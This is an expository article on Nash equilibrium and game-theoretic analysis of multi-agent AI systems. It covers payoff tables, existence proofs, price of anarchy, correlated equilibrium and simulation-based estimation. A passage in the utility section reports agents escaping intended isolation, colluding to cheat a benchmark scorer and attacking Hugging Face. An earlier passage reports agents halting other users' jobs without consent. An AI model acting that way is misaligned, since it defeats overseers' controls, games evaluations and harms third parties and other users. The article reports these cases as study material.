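# Nash equilibrium in multi-agent AI systems: cooperation, competition and consensus

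## Games, strategies and the Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the general idea in 1950, and it has become the most widely used tool for working out which strategies decision-makers with separate aims may settle on. Economists apply it to auctions and price competition, political scientists to arms control, and biologists to animal behaviour. Computer scientists apply it to multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs act in a shared environment and the success of each depends partly on what the others do. Examples include trading programs in one market and language models that divide a job among themselves.

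Here, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions. It is a player when an analyst treats it as a participant in a game, with its own ranking of the outcomes.

### Players, actions and utilities

In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) represent a strategic game as a triple (N, A, u). N is a finite set of players, A lists the actions available to each player, and u gives each player a utility function, which assigns a number, the player's payoff, to every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing one another's choices.

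A utility function need not be selfish. If an agent is built to look after a user, its utility function includes the user's welfare. The exact numbers don't mean much either, since adding 100 to all of one player's payoffs, or doubling them, doesn't change how that player should act. One player's 3 therefore can't be compared with another player's 3, which makes it a problem to add payoffs across players.

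The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, invented it in 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994). In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

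| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff either way, and the same holds for the column player. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, said that one strategy dominates another when it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do, and noted that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy. So both players defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Any payoffs in the same order (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0) produce the same result, at least when the players meet only once; repeated play allows other strategies. A social dilemma is a game in which individually best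 choices leave everyone worse off than joint cooperation would.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Dominance settles the prisoner's dilemma, but in most games the best action depends on what the others do. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the most utility, given the strategies of the others. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player, and it is a Nash equilibrium when every strategy in it is a best response to the rest. In symbols, let s be the profile, sᵢ the strategy of player i, and s₋ᵢ the strategies of everybody else. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

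uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ. The term s₋ᵢ is the same on both sides, so the test covers one player moving while the others stay put. Two players moving together might both gain, as they would by leaving mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The game requires only that each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing.

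| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each hunter's best response is to match the other, choosing stag against stag (2 rather than 1) and hare against hare (1 rather than 0). Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, even though both hunters prefer the stag. Each equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who switches alone loses by it. Weak equilibria are less secure because a player can switch alone without losing anything. Nash gave a two-player example in which both get 1 if they both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0, but Nash labelled it an example of instability.

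Matching pennies has no equilibrium of this simple sort. Each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, the losing player would rather have shown the other side, so an equilibrium requires letting players randomise. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Players then compare average payoffs. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. The row player expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If these differ, the row player should always show the better side, which the column player could exploit. They are equal only at q = 1/2. The same calculation for the other player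 gives 1/2, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads with probability 1/2.

Mixing adds a third equilibrium to the stag hunt. If each hunter goes for the stag with probability 1/2, hunting stag yields 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither hunter can do better by changing strategy. Mixing adds no equilibrium to the prisoner's dilemma, because any probability of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff.

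It is unclear whether players really randomise, though a goalkeeper facing a penalty perhaps does. Shoham and Leyton-Brown list other ways to interpret the probabilities in a mixed strategy: they may describe what the other players believe, how often a player takes each action over many rounds, or what share of a large population takes each action. The population interpretation suits systems of many agents with fixed behaviour, because no single agent needs to randomise.

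### Deviation gain and approximate equilibrium

Players seldom satisfy the equilibrium inequality exactly, so it is useful to have a measure of how far they miss it. The deviation gain of player i at a profile s is the most that player could gain by changing strategy alone:

gᵢ(s) = max uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s),

where the maximum runs over all strategies tᵢ. It is never negative, since staying put is one of the options, and it is zero for every player exactly when s is a Nash equilibrium. A player's average payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so some pure action always does at least as well as any mixture. To find the gain, it is enough to try each action in turn.

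In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 5 − 3 = 2 by deviating alone from mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads 51% of the time and the opponent tosses a fair coin, the opponent could gain 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 a round by always showing tails instead. A profile is an ε-equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium, if no player can gain more than some small amount ε by deviating alone, so this matching pennies profile is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.02.

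The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, and a small ε does not mean that the players are near an exact equilibrium. For example, if the prisoner's dilemma payoffs change from 5, 3, 1, 0 to 3.01, 3, 1, 0.99, mutual cooperation becomes an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01. The only exact equilibrium is still mutual defection, which gives each player a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

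### Cooperation and competition as properties of the payoffs

The payoff table determines whether players are partners or rivals. Games of common interest are at one extreme, where all players have the same utility for every outcome. For example, two drivers meeting on a road without traffic rules both want to keep to the same side, but do not care which. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are at the other extreme, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Being zero-sum is a restriction only for two-player games, because an analyst can make any game sum to zero by adding a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff offsets the total of the others.

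Most interactions lie between pure cooperation and pure competition. The *Multiagent Systems* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of two neighbouring shops whose owners both want a clean street but compete for the same customers. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt also have mixed motives. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure the other will cooperate still does better by defecting, whereas in the stag hunt that player does better by cooperating.

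A third mixed-motive game is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to see a film together but prefer different films. Each gets 2 if they see their own favourite together, 1 if they see the other's favourite together and 0 if they go separately. Seeing either film together is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, but it gives each an expected payoff of only 2/3, less than the 1 that either would get by seeing the other's favourite together.

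Game theorists call all the games above non-cooperative. Nash introduced the distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games, and Harsanyi explains in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published that players can make enforceable agreements in a cooperative game but not in a non-cooperative one. Two hunters who both go for the stag are playing a non-cooperative game, even though they are cooperating in the everyday sense.

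### Nash's existence theorem

Before Nash, John von Neumann had worked out the theory of two-person zero-sum games. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved the much broader result that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may use mixed strategies. His two-page proof used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. His 1951 paper gave a more elementary proof using Brouwer's theorem that any continuous map of a solid ball (or any shape that can be deformed into one) to itself leaves at least one point in place.

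The idea is to build a map that nudges every player towards better actions. At a profile s, let φᵢ(a) be what player i would gain by switching to action a, or zero if switching would not help. The map replaces the probability of each action by

sᵢ′(a) = (sᵢ(a) + φᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ φᵢ(b)),

with the sum running over all of the player's actions b. Actions that promise a gain receive extra weight, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one again. The map is continuous, and the set of all mixed profiles has the right shape, so by Brouwer's theorem some profile does not move. That profile must be an equilibrium. Among the actions a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's own average, so its φ is zero and its new probability is the old one divided by 1 + Σ φᵢ(b). The probability can stay the same only if the sum is zero, which means that no action offers that player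 a gain.

Nash also showed that the equilibrium can respect the symmetries of the game, so if the players are interchangeable, there is an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixed strategy. This is the natural equilibrium to consider when the players are identical copies of one program, although its outcome may be bad, as the traffic example below shows.

The theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists. There may be several, as in the stag hunt, and Nash pointed out that outside two-person zero-sum games they can have different payoffs. In a two-person zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Other games need not have this property. In the stag hunt, stag and hare are both equilibrium strategies, but if one hunter chooses stag and the other hare, they get 0 and 1 respectively, and this outcome is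 not an equilibrium.

Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point. In the worst case, finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as finding fixed points in general, as Roth notes in the lecture slides *Correlated Equilibria* (2025). A more basic problem is why players would be at an equilibrium at all. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) described the reasoning as circular, because player 1 has reason to play the equilibrium strategy only if player 2 will, and vice versa. He wrote that the concept makes sense if each player for some reason already knows what the others are doing, which he thought was a restrictive assumption.

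Nash's thesis gave two reasons to expect players to play an equilibrium. The first is that an equilibrium is the only prediction that rational players could all believe without giving any of them a reason to deviate from it. The second, which he called the "mass action" interpretation, is that members of large populations learn from experience which actions pay. The second seems more promising for AI agents, but it depends on how they learn, and learning does not always lead to an equilibrium.

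### How bad an equilibrium can be

Since one player's utility is not comparable with another's, the safest standard for judging an outcome avoids adding them. One profile Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. A profile that no other profile Pareto-dominates is Pareto-efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, which is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. The standard is weak, however, because the outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 is also Pareto-efficient, as is every profile in a zero-sum game.

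When outcomes can be measured on a common scale, such as delay or money, we can calculate how much worse they are when agents don't coordinate. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of a 1999 paper, defines the price of anarchy as the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. It studies a network in which agents choose among parallel links. Suppose two agents, each with one unit of traffic, choose between two identical links, and the cost is the load on the busier link. The best arrangement puts one agent on each link, at a cost of 1. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to choose at random. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units, so the expected cost is 1.5 and the ratio is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however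 many agents there are.

The price of stability compares the *best* equilibrium with the optimum. In the two-link example it is 1, because the optimum, taking separate links, is itself an equilibrium. The price of stability can be much lower than the price of anarchy. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues consider k players who all need to connect the same two points and split the cost of any link they share. One link costs 1 and another costs k. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. Everyone using the expensive link is therefore an equilibrium, although its total cost is k times the minimum.

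Sometimes even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum. In another of their examples, k players have different destinations and can share a path costing slightly more than 1, while player i also has a private path costing 1/i. If everyone shares the common path, each player's share is slightly more than 1/k, so player k switches to the private path. This raises the other players' shares, so player k − 1 leaves too, and so on until everyone is on a private path. The total cost is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 5.2 for a hundred players. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that under this cost-sharing rule the price of stability is never higher than that sum. They see the price of stability as the relevant measure when a protocol designer can propose a solution to everyone at once and only needs to make sure that nobody wants to leave it.

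For payoffs that players want to maximise, the ratio is inverted to put the optimum over the equilibrium, so a larger number still means a greater loss. Some authors keep the equilibrium on top and report fractions below 1. The prisoner's dilemma has a best total of 6 and an equilibrium total of 2, so both prices are 3. In the stag hunt, the best total is 4 and the worst equilibrium gives 2, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1. These figures depend on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the players' choice unchanged but lowers the price of anarchy to 206/202, or about 1.02. Roughgarden stresses in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) that a bound on equilibria is informative only if the players reach an equilibrium.

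### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently. Drivers at a crossroads do better than that, because they can all see the traffic light. Roth gives the situation these payoffs:

| Crossroads | Stop | Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each driver waits with probability 100/101. This equilibrium treats the drivers alike but works badly. Both wait about 98% of the time, they crash about once in ten thousand times, and each gets an average payoff of 0. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, each half the time, gives both an average payoff of 1/2 and no crashes. The drivers cannot produce this pattern by randomizing independently.

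Obeying the light is in each driver's interest. A driver who sees red knows the other has green, so going would yield −100 instead of 0. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, and gets 1 by going. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a random device recommends an action to each player and no player gains by departing from it as long as the others follow their recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation carries no information about anyone else's.

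A device that privately recommends a move to each player can do better than any lottery over Nash equilibria. Aumann shows this with the game of chicken, in which two players can each yield or press on. Both get 6 if both yield, and both get 0 if both press on. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Lotteries over the Nash equilibria give the players at most 4⅔ each when they share equally. Suppose instead that a device picks one of the three outcomes other than both pressing on, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or press on, so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and pressing on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player told to press on knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 instead of 6. Both players therefore follow the recommendations, and they average 5 each.

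Aumann's main theorem also bears on the circularity he complained of, because it does not require the players to have guessed one another's strategies. It does make the strong assumption that they start from the same prior probabilities. If they do, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected utility given their information, then to an outside observer their choices follow a correlated equilibrium. This holds even if no one built a signalling device and no player knows what the others are doing.

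A signal cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, a player told to cooperate gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The player therefore does better by ignoring the recommendation, whatever it implies about the other's move.

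## Describing a population of AI agents as a game

The games in the previous section came with players, actions and payoffs already defined. An analyst modeling real AI agents has to choose these, and the same software can have different equilibria depending on the choice.

Suppose three purchasing agents each buy for a different shop from one supplier. Each shop needs 6 crates a week and has no use for more. The supplier has only 12 crates, which it divides in proportion to the orders. An agent can order the 6 crates its shop needs or pay a fee worth 1.5 crates to inflate the order to 12. Its payoff is the number of useful crates it receives, minus any fee.

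| Other agents that inflate | Payoff from ordering 6 | Payoff from ordering 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4.5 |
| One | 3 | 3.3 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Inflating gives the higher payoff in every row, so the only equilibrium is for all three agents to inflate. Each then gets 2.5, although each would get 4 if they all ordered honestly. This is a social dilemma, at least if each agent is a separate player that cares only about its own shop.

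### The players

The player could be the running copy of a model, the model behind many copies, the user or the developer. Suppose one model runs two of the three purchasing agents and aims for the highest total payoff for their two shops. If the third agent orders honestly, the pair gets a total of 8 if both order honestly, 7.5 if one inflates its order and 6.6 if both do. If the third agent inflates, the totals are 6, 5.7 and 5. The model therefore does best to order honestly for both shops, whatever the third agent does. The third agent still inflates and gets 4.5, while the other two get 3 each. A single player in charge of all three agents would order honestly for all of them, and each shop would get 4.

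*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of shared control in general. In its theoretical model, a few language models advise a large population of clients, who meet at random to play a game. Each language model aims to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. If each one advises clients in only one role, such as buyers, and so is never on more than one side of an encounter, the equilibria are the same as if the clients chose for themselves.

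Their version of the prisoner's dilemma resembles the case of the three shops. Two players who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One model advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large model tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, and the small model tells its clients to defect. The large model's clients do worse, averaging −2.3 compared with −0.4 for the small model's, but both groups do better than the −4 they would get if everyone defected.

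In other games, advising a large share of the players helps, and in one example from Shaki and colleagues the mid-sized model's clients do best. Ten players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and a prize of 100 goes to any group of exactly four who picked the same number. If two such groups form, they split the prize. One model advises five of the players, a second advises four and a third advises one. In the equilibrium the paper describes, the two larger models each draw a number at random and have four clients pick it. Both groups usually win, so they get about 50 each, but the largest model has a fifth client who wins nothing. The largest model's clients average 9.998, compared with 12.25 for the mid-sized model's clients and 0 for the smallest model's only client.

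These results assume that clients obey their adviser and that the adviser pursues their total payoff. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future, since developers today typically optimise models to give each user a useful response. For now there seems to be little reason to treat a model with many users as one player, even if its copies often act alike.

When agents work for different people, it is more natural to start from the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs, much as the shops share the stock. With Claude Opus 5, the separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible value even though they could message one another, while the single agent achieved 64%.

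Many agents never acted at all, so self-interest alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Leaving a user's jobs undone is rarely a best response for that user, so these outcomes were probably not equilibria among the users. A game with users as players can show what their agents have an incentive to do, but evidence of the agents' behavior is needed to establish whether they do it.

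A reasonable rule is that the player is whoever can change the behaviour during the period under study. Within a week, only the purchasing agent can change its order. Over a few months, the shop owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model, and over a longer period the developer can retrain the model.

### The actions

The purchasing agents above can only choose the size of an order, whereas language-model agents can also send messages and use software tools. In Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget environment, agents could use tools to stop other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank these jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. An analyst who modelled only each agent's token requests would have missed this behaviour.

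Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a language-model agent's actions are all the texts it might produce, so the set of actions is open-ended. This is a problem because each additional action could make an equilibrium claim false. In the purchasing game, all three agents inflating to 12 is an equilibrium when the order form allows only 6 or 12. If the form also allows an order of 24 for the same fee, an agent that switches to 24 gets 6 crates and a payoff of 4.5, so its deviation gain rises from 0 to 2.

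If the form accepts any whole number for the same fee, the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Whatever the others do, an agent that orders enough is almost certain to get very nearly 6 crates, and 6 crates are worth 4.5 after the fee. In equilibrium, each agent would therefore need an average payoff of at least 4.5, or 13.5 for the three of them, but the supplier has only 12 crates.

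Nash's theorem covers only games with a finite number of actions. It applies in principle to agents that send texts of limited length, because the number of such texts is finite, but nobody could test every message an agent might send. In practice, a claim that language-model agents are in equilibrium means that no agent could do better by switching, on its own, to any of a particular list of alternatives.

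*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) treats the prompt as the action, which keeps the list of actions short. Each player picks a prompt from a list, and a fixed language model uses the prompt and the player's information to assign a probability to each move. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another prompt on their list. If the lists are finite, Nash's theorem applies. This approach makes sense when the user is the player, since users can rewrite a prompt but don't choose each move.

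Zhu's example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Player A has one prompt that leads the model to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Player D has one that leads to probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each player also has a prompt that leads the model to play all three moves with equal probability. Zhu presents the two uneven mixtures as an equilibrium and gives A's payoff as about 0.075, but the correct payoff is 0, because A's probabilities of winning and losing are both 0.32. The payoff is also 0 for the other three pairs of prompts, so all four pairs are equilibria.

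The example still illustrates Zhu's point that an equilibrium among prompts need not be an equilibrium among moves. If the players could choose their moves directly, each could gain by always playing scissors against the other's uneven mixture. A would gain 0.1 and D would gain 0.4.

### Markov games

One week's orders may affect the next week's stock. A Markov game allows for this by adding a set of states. In each state the players choose actions simultaneously, and the state and the actions determine the immediate payoffs and the probability of each next state. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state.

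The players now choose policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state s to player i is the expected sum of that player's payoffs from then on,

Vᵢ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the payoff now, r₁ is the payoff one period later, and so on. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much later payoffs count. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no player can increase the value of any state by changing only their own policy.

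Suppose any inflated order leads the supplier to cut its weekly stock permanently from 12 crates to 6. Once there are only 6 crates, inflating no longer benefits an agent, and honest agents get 2 each per week. If the others order honestly from the start, an agent that does the same gets 4 every week, worth 4/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that inflates gets 4.5 in the first week and 2 in each later week, worth 4.5 + 2γ/(1 − γ). Honest ordering is worth more whenever γ is above 0.2, so it is an equilibrium for agents that give even moderate weight to future rewards, and no agent has to punish another. Everyone inflating in the first week is also an equilibrium, because one agent ordering honestly would not prevent the cut if the others inflate.

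The analyst has to decide what to include in the state. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models sellers that repeatedly set prices, with a state that includes only the prices in one round. A state this small may leave out something important for language-model agents, which can respond to anything in their context, including a message from weeks ago.

### The utility

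An analyst could base a purchasing agent's utility on its instructions, its training reward, the shop owner's interests or its behaviour. These can conflict. If the agent was instructed to get as many crates as possible, utility based on its instructions would increase with each extra crate, even if the shop could not sell it. Its training might instead have rewarded convincing reports about purchases.

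Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to infer utilities from behaviour. Their Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of all bids, and its payoff is the value of that share minus the bid. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 at equilibrium and each gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but its payoff rises to 0.9.

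Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round converged to the equilibrium. When the prompt instead covered ten rounds and explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, the agents moved close to the best joint outcome. Bids of 0.1 are not an equilibrium of a single round, because either agent could gain about 0.31 by raising its bid to 0.35. Yao and colleagues account for the low bids with a utility that adds the other agents' payoffs, weighted by θ, to the agent's own and subtracts a penalty for bidding differently from the others.

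A fairly small θ would be enough to solve the purchasing dilemma. If the others order honestly, an agent that inflates its order gains 0.5 and reduces the other two shops' payoffs by 1 each, so inflating is worthwhile only if 2θ is less than 0.5. When θ is above 0.25, ordering honestly is best whatever the others do. But it is hard to say whether θ describes Gemini Pro or the prompt, which told the agents to try low bids, to match an opponent who did the same and to punish one who took advantage. The inference can also be circular, because an analyst can always find some utility that makes the observed behaviour a best response. The inferred utility is informative only if it also predicts what the agents do in other games.

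An incident in July 2026 is a less artificial test of the assumption that agents are self-interested. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Most were copies of an unreleased model, and each had its own hacking task in a benchmark, although many of the tasks were impossible. The agents collaborated on ways to cheat the automated scorer, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that some agents volunteered for experiments that risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others.

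Volunteering may still fit a utility that counts only the agent's own task, because several of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose. One had a large budget remaining but believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its utility might already be near zero.

Suppose an agent values its own success at 1 and each other agent's success at w. If volunteering lowers its own chance of success by p and adds an average of b successes among the others, the agent should volunteer when wb exceeds p. When p is almost zero, even a tiny w is enough. The cases therefore suggest that these agents gave some weight to others, or that they yielded to pressure, but they are weak evidence that an agent would give up a good chance of success. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version shortly before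 submitting its task, because it thought the risk of failing was too high for the benefit.

METR also found that agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task, and it did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. This is harder to explain by self-interest, although sharing usually took little effort. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warns that these agents were often unreliable, so any conclusion about motives is tentative.

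i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents too agreeable to refuse, they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or developers may have trained them on rewards for group success. These hypotheses suggest different models. With a group reward, the group's success is the natural utility. An agent that is merely agreeable has no fixed weight on others, because what it does depends on who asks and how insistently.

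The right utility also depends on the purpose of the analysis. To predict orders, an analyst should include any concern for others that the agents reliably show. To judge whether the arrangement will last, the analyst should give more weight to the owners' interests. If all three purchasing agents are generous and order honestly, any one owner can gain 0.5 a week by switching to a selfish agent.

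### Information and beliefs

So far, each purchasing agent has known what the other shops need. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called its type, and beliefs about the other players' types. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff for every type it might have, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies.

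Suppose each shop is either busy, needing 6 crates, or quiet, needing 3, and only its own agent knows which. If the others order honestly, a busy agent that inflates its order always gets 6 crates, for a payoff of 4.5 after the fee. If it orders honestly, it gets 6 crates when both other shops are quiet, 4.8 when one is and 4 when neither is. With each shop busy half the time, the average is 4.9, more than the 4.5 from inflating. A quiet agent that orders honestly is never more than 0.6 crates short, so it has no reason to pay the fee either. Honest ordering is therefore an equilibrium as long as the chance that a shop is busy is below about 71%.

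This calculation assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs. Yao and colleagues found that agents without information about their opponents' valuations assumed those valuations matched their own. A purchasing agent for a busy shop that reasoned this way would expect the other shops to be busy too and would inflate its order even when honest ordering was an equilibrium.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, show how much behaviour can depend on information when the actions and payoffs stay the same. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on one of two servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still gave its capacity as zero. In one experiment with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, none of the 1,152 decisions went to the recovered server unless the instructions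 explained that it could recover. With that explanation and a more detailed report that dated each server's status separately, 58% of Luna's choices and 99% of Haiku's went to the recovered server. With the explanation and a compact report of the same capacities, only about 1% did. A standard Bayesian model would not predict this difference, because both reports described the same delayed capacities.

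Better information did not bring the agents to an equilibrium. In another experiment, nine Haiku agents still had jobs to complete, and the recovered server could handle six jobs while the other could handle two. After seeing a record that the recovered server worked, all nine chose it. Each had a 6/9 chance of success, but any one of them would certainly have succeeded by switching alone to the idle server, so the deviation gain was 1/3.

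Some researchers build the equilibrium into the agents' design. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes ECON, a framework that treats coordination between language models as a game of incomplete information and searches for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In this framework, agents that coordinate through beliefs about one another can do better than agents using simple schemes that rely on resource-intensive messages.

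### Estimating the payoffs by simulation

When a policy consists of a language model, a prompt and a set of tools, an analyst can't calculate the payoffs by hand but can estimate them by running the agents. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on this approach. The analyst chooses some policies, simulates combinations of them many times, enters the average scores in a payoff table and looks for equilibria. Purchasing was one of the earliest applications. In a 2001 thesis, William Walsh simulated bidding strategies for agents forming supply chains, and a later study investigated why a 2003 tournament of supply-chain agents had bouts of ruinous price cutting.

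The policies can take many forms. Luo and colleagues combine a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for updating it during play, so learning is part of the strategy. In *CoopEval* (2026), the players are users, who each choose a language model to play on their behalf. *Game of Phones* (2026) builds a zero-sum payoff table from simulated calls between a scammer and a bot that baits scammers, computes the table's equilibrium by linear programming, and compares it with how the language models play.

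The table grows quickly as agents and policies are added. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, so three agents with two policies have four combinations, while sixteen agents with ten policies have about two million.

The entries contain sampling error because they are averages from a limited number of runs. If every entry is within δ of the true average, a change of policy that looks unprofitable in the table can gain at most 2δ in the simulated game, because the table may overstate the payoff from staying by δ and understate the payoff from switching by δ. An exact equilibrium of the table is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game with ε = 2δ, as long as the players can use only the policies in the table.

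In the purchasing game, an agent facing two inflated orders gets 2.5 by inflating and 2.4 by ordering honestly. If payoffs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 20 runs would have a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the difference. The table could easily have these two payoffs in the wrong order, and the game would then appear to have an equilibrium in which two agents inflate and one orders honestly. Estimating each average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 runs per combination.

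More runs do not help if the table omits an important policy. Suppose an agent could gain 2 by ordering 24 when everyone else inflates. A table that includes only orders of 6 and 12 will still show everyone inflating as an equilibrium, however precise its averages are. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes a partial remedy called policy-space response oracles. The method starts with a small table, finds an equilibrium, searches for a policy that does well against it, adds that policy and repeats. If the search finds no improvement, a better policy may still exist.

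Wellman and colleagues add that the simulator itself may differ from the real situation. For example, a simulated supplier might accept every order without question, while a real one would query an order for 24 crates from a small shop.

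## When agents reach an equilibrium and stay there

Finding an equilibrium in a payoff table does not show that the agents will play it. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but agents that start elsewhere may never reach one. Agents that do reach one may not return to it after a disturbance, such as a software update that changes how a few of them behave, so an analyst has to show separately that they will reach it and that they will return.

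### Best responses that go round in circles

Suppose two agents play matching pennies repeatedly and take turns switching to the best response to the other's latest choice. Both start with heads, so the row player is winning. The column player switches to tails, the row player follows, the column player goes back to heads, and the row player follows again. After four switches they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats for as long as they play.

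Over the whole cycle, each agent shows heads half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency. The agents still aren't playing the equilibrium, because an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every round. In the previous section's purchasing game, by contrast, inflating the order is best whatever the others do, so the agents reach the equilibrium once each has moved.

### No-regret learning

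Many learning rules are less naive than this. An agent's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the moves the others actually made, minus the total it did earn. A no-regret rule drives the average regret per round to zero or below in the long run, however the others play. One such rule, multiplicative weights, gives every action a weight and increases the weights of actions that earned more or would have earned more. The agent picks actions at random in proportion to their weights.

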